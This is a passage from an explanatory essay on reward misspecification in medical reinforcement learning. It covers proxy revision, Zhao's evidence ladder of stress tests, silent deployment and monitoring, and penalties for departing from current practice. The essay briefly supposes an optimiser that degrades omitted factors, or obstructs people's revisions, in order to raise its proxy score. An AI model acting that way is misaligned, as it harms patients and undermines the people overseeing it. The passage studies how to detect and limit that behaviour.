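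The guarantee requires an efficient optimiser that lowers an omitted factor only as far as necessary to improve the proxy. An inefficient one could do great damage for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The optimiser must also change the state slowly enough for people to keep up and must not obstruct their revisions. The proof assumes that returns do not increase as a factor improves.

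Improvement is guaranteed only until the most sensitive factors tie with the next one, which can happen before the patient reaches the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by revising the proxy at each review to include only the most and least sensitive factors, and requiring the optimiser to leave the rest unchanged. Repeating this would eventually bring all four scores in the example to 5, for the maximum total of 20.

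The reviewer, however, has to know how sensitive every factor is, including those outside the proxy. Revision therefore helps when designers know what matters but can't put it all into one objective, but not with a factor nobody has noticed. Reviewers can also miss delayed harm. A patient may report less pain at each weekly review of an opioid dose while becoming dependent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present these results as theory, not as a test of how well people revise a working system.

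### Checking before and after use

Revising the objective can help only after someone discovers what is missing. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the checks a medical system needs into six steps. Developers should justify the decision problem and its reward on clinical grounds, check that past records can support the comparison, estimate the policy's results, stress-test it, study it prospectively, and monitor it after launch. The ladder is one author's proposal, based on a narrative review, and has not been shown to prevent harm.

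A stress test should include changes to the reward. Zhao argues that if small changes produce very different policies, they have revealed a fault in the objective rather than a winning policy. Roggeveen and colleagues found such a fault when they changed the weights in their ventilator study. Changing the weights can't expose an omitted factor, so developers also need to score the finished policy on measures outside the reward. For an insulin system, these might include weight gain, the cost of treatment and the number of night-time alarms.

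Prospective testing can begin with *silent deployment*, in which the system makes recommendations for real patients but no clinician sees them. Researchers can catch strange advice this way before it reaches anyone, but they can't learn how the advice would affect patients. So later studies have to let clinicians use the system and record when they ignore or change its recommendations. Zhao recommends controlled trials where the risks and outcomes warrant them, because a good score on past records doesn't show how clinicians will adapt to the system.

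Zhao recommends monitoring what the system does after launch, how different groups of patients fare, how often clinicians overrule it, and whether data quality changes. A large change should lead to a review, a new prospective test or a return to the previous version.

Outcomes the system was not trained on are especially useful here, because it has not learned to improve them at the expense of everything else. ACCORD's separate count of deaths served this purpose. If developers respond to a bad result by adding that outcome to the reward, they will need other outcomes to watch.

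Monitoring detects common harms sooner than rare ones. In ACCORD, intensive treatment raised the yearly rate of severe low blood sugar from 1.0% to 3.1%. A comparison would need to follow about 700 patients in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. The increase in deaths was smaller and took years to detect.

### When current practice is poor

The main objection to this caution is that it can preserve harmful practices as well as good ones. If a system had learned from doctors who routinely prescribed encainide after a heart attack, a penalty for departing from their practice would have discouraged it from stopping the drug, even though it caused extra deaths in CAST. In the epidemic simulator, the most successful cautious policy gave up about four-fifths of the possible improvement.

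One reply is that designers can choose a better base policy than average practice, such as the practice of the best hospitals or a treatment that has done well in a trial. If they don't know of anything better than current practice, they have little reason to trust a large departure from it just because it scores well on an incomplete objective. The right amount of caution also depends on the patient, since someone whose current treatment isn't working has less to lose from a change.

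Designers can also move away from poor practice in stages, by allowing a small departure, testing it in a trial that counts outcomes outside the objective, and making the new policy the base for the next stage if patients do better. With a correlation of 0.8, raising a drug's use from one decision in a thousand to one in a hundred requires a proxy gain of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for going straight to one in ten. But each stage takes time, so patients who would have benefited from the larger change have to wait.

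If doctors never use a treatment, even a single use by the system makes its departure from current practice infinite under Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. A system that stays near current practice will therefore not discover the treatment. People have to decide to test it in a trial before the system can learn whether it works.
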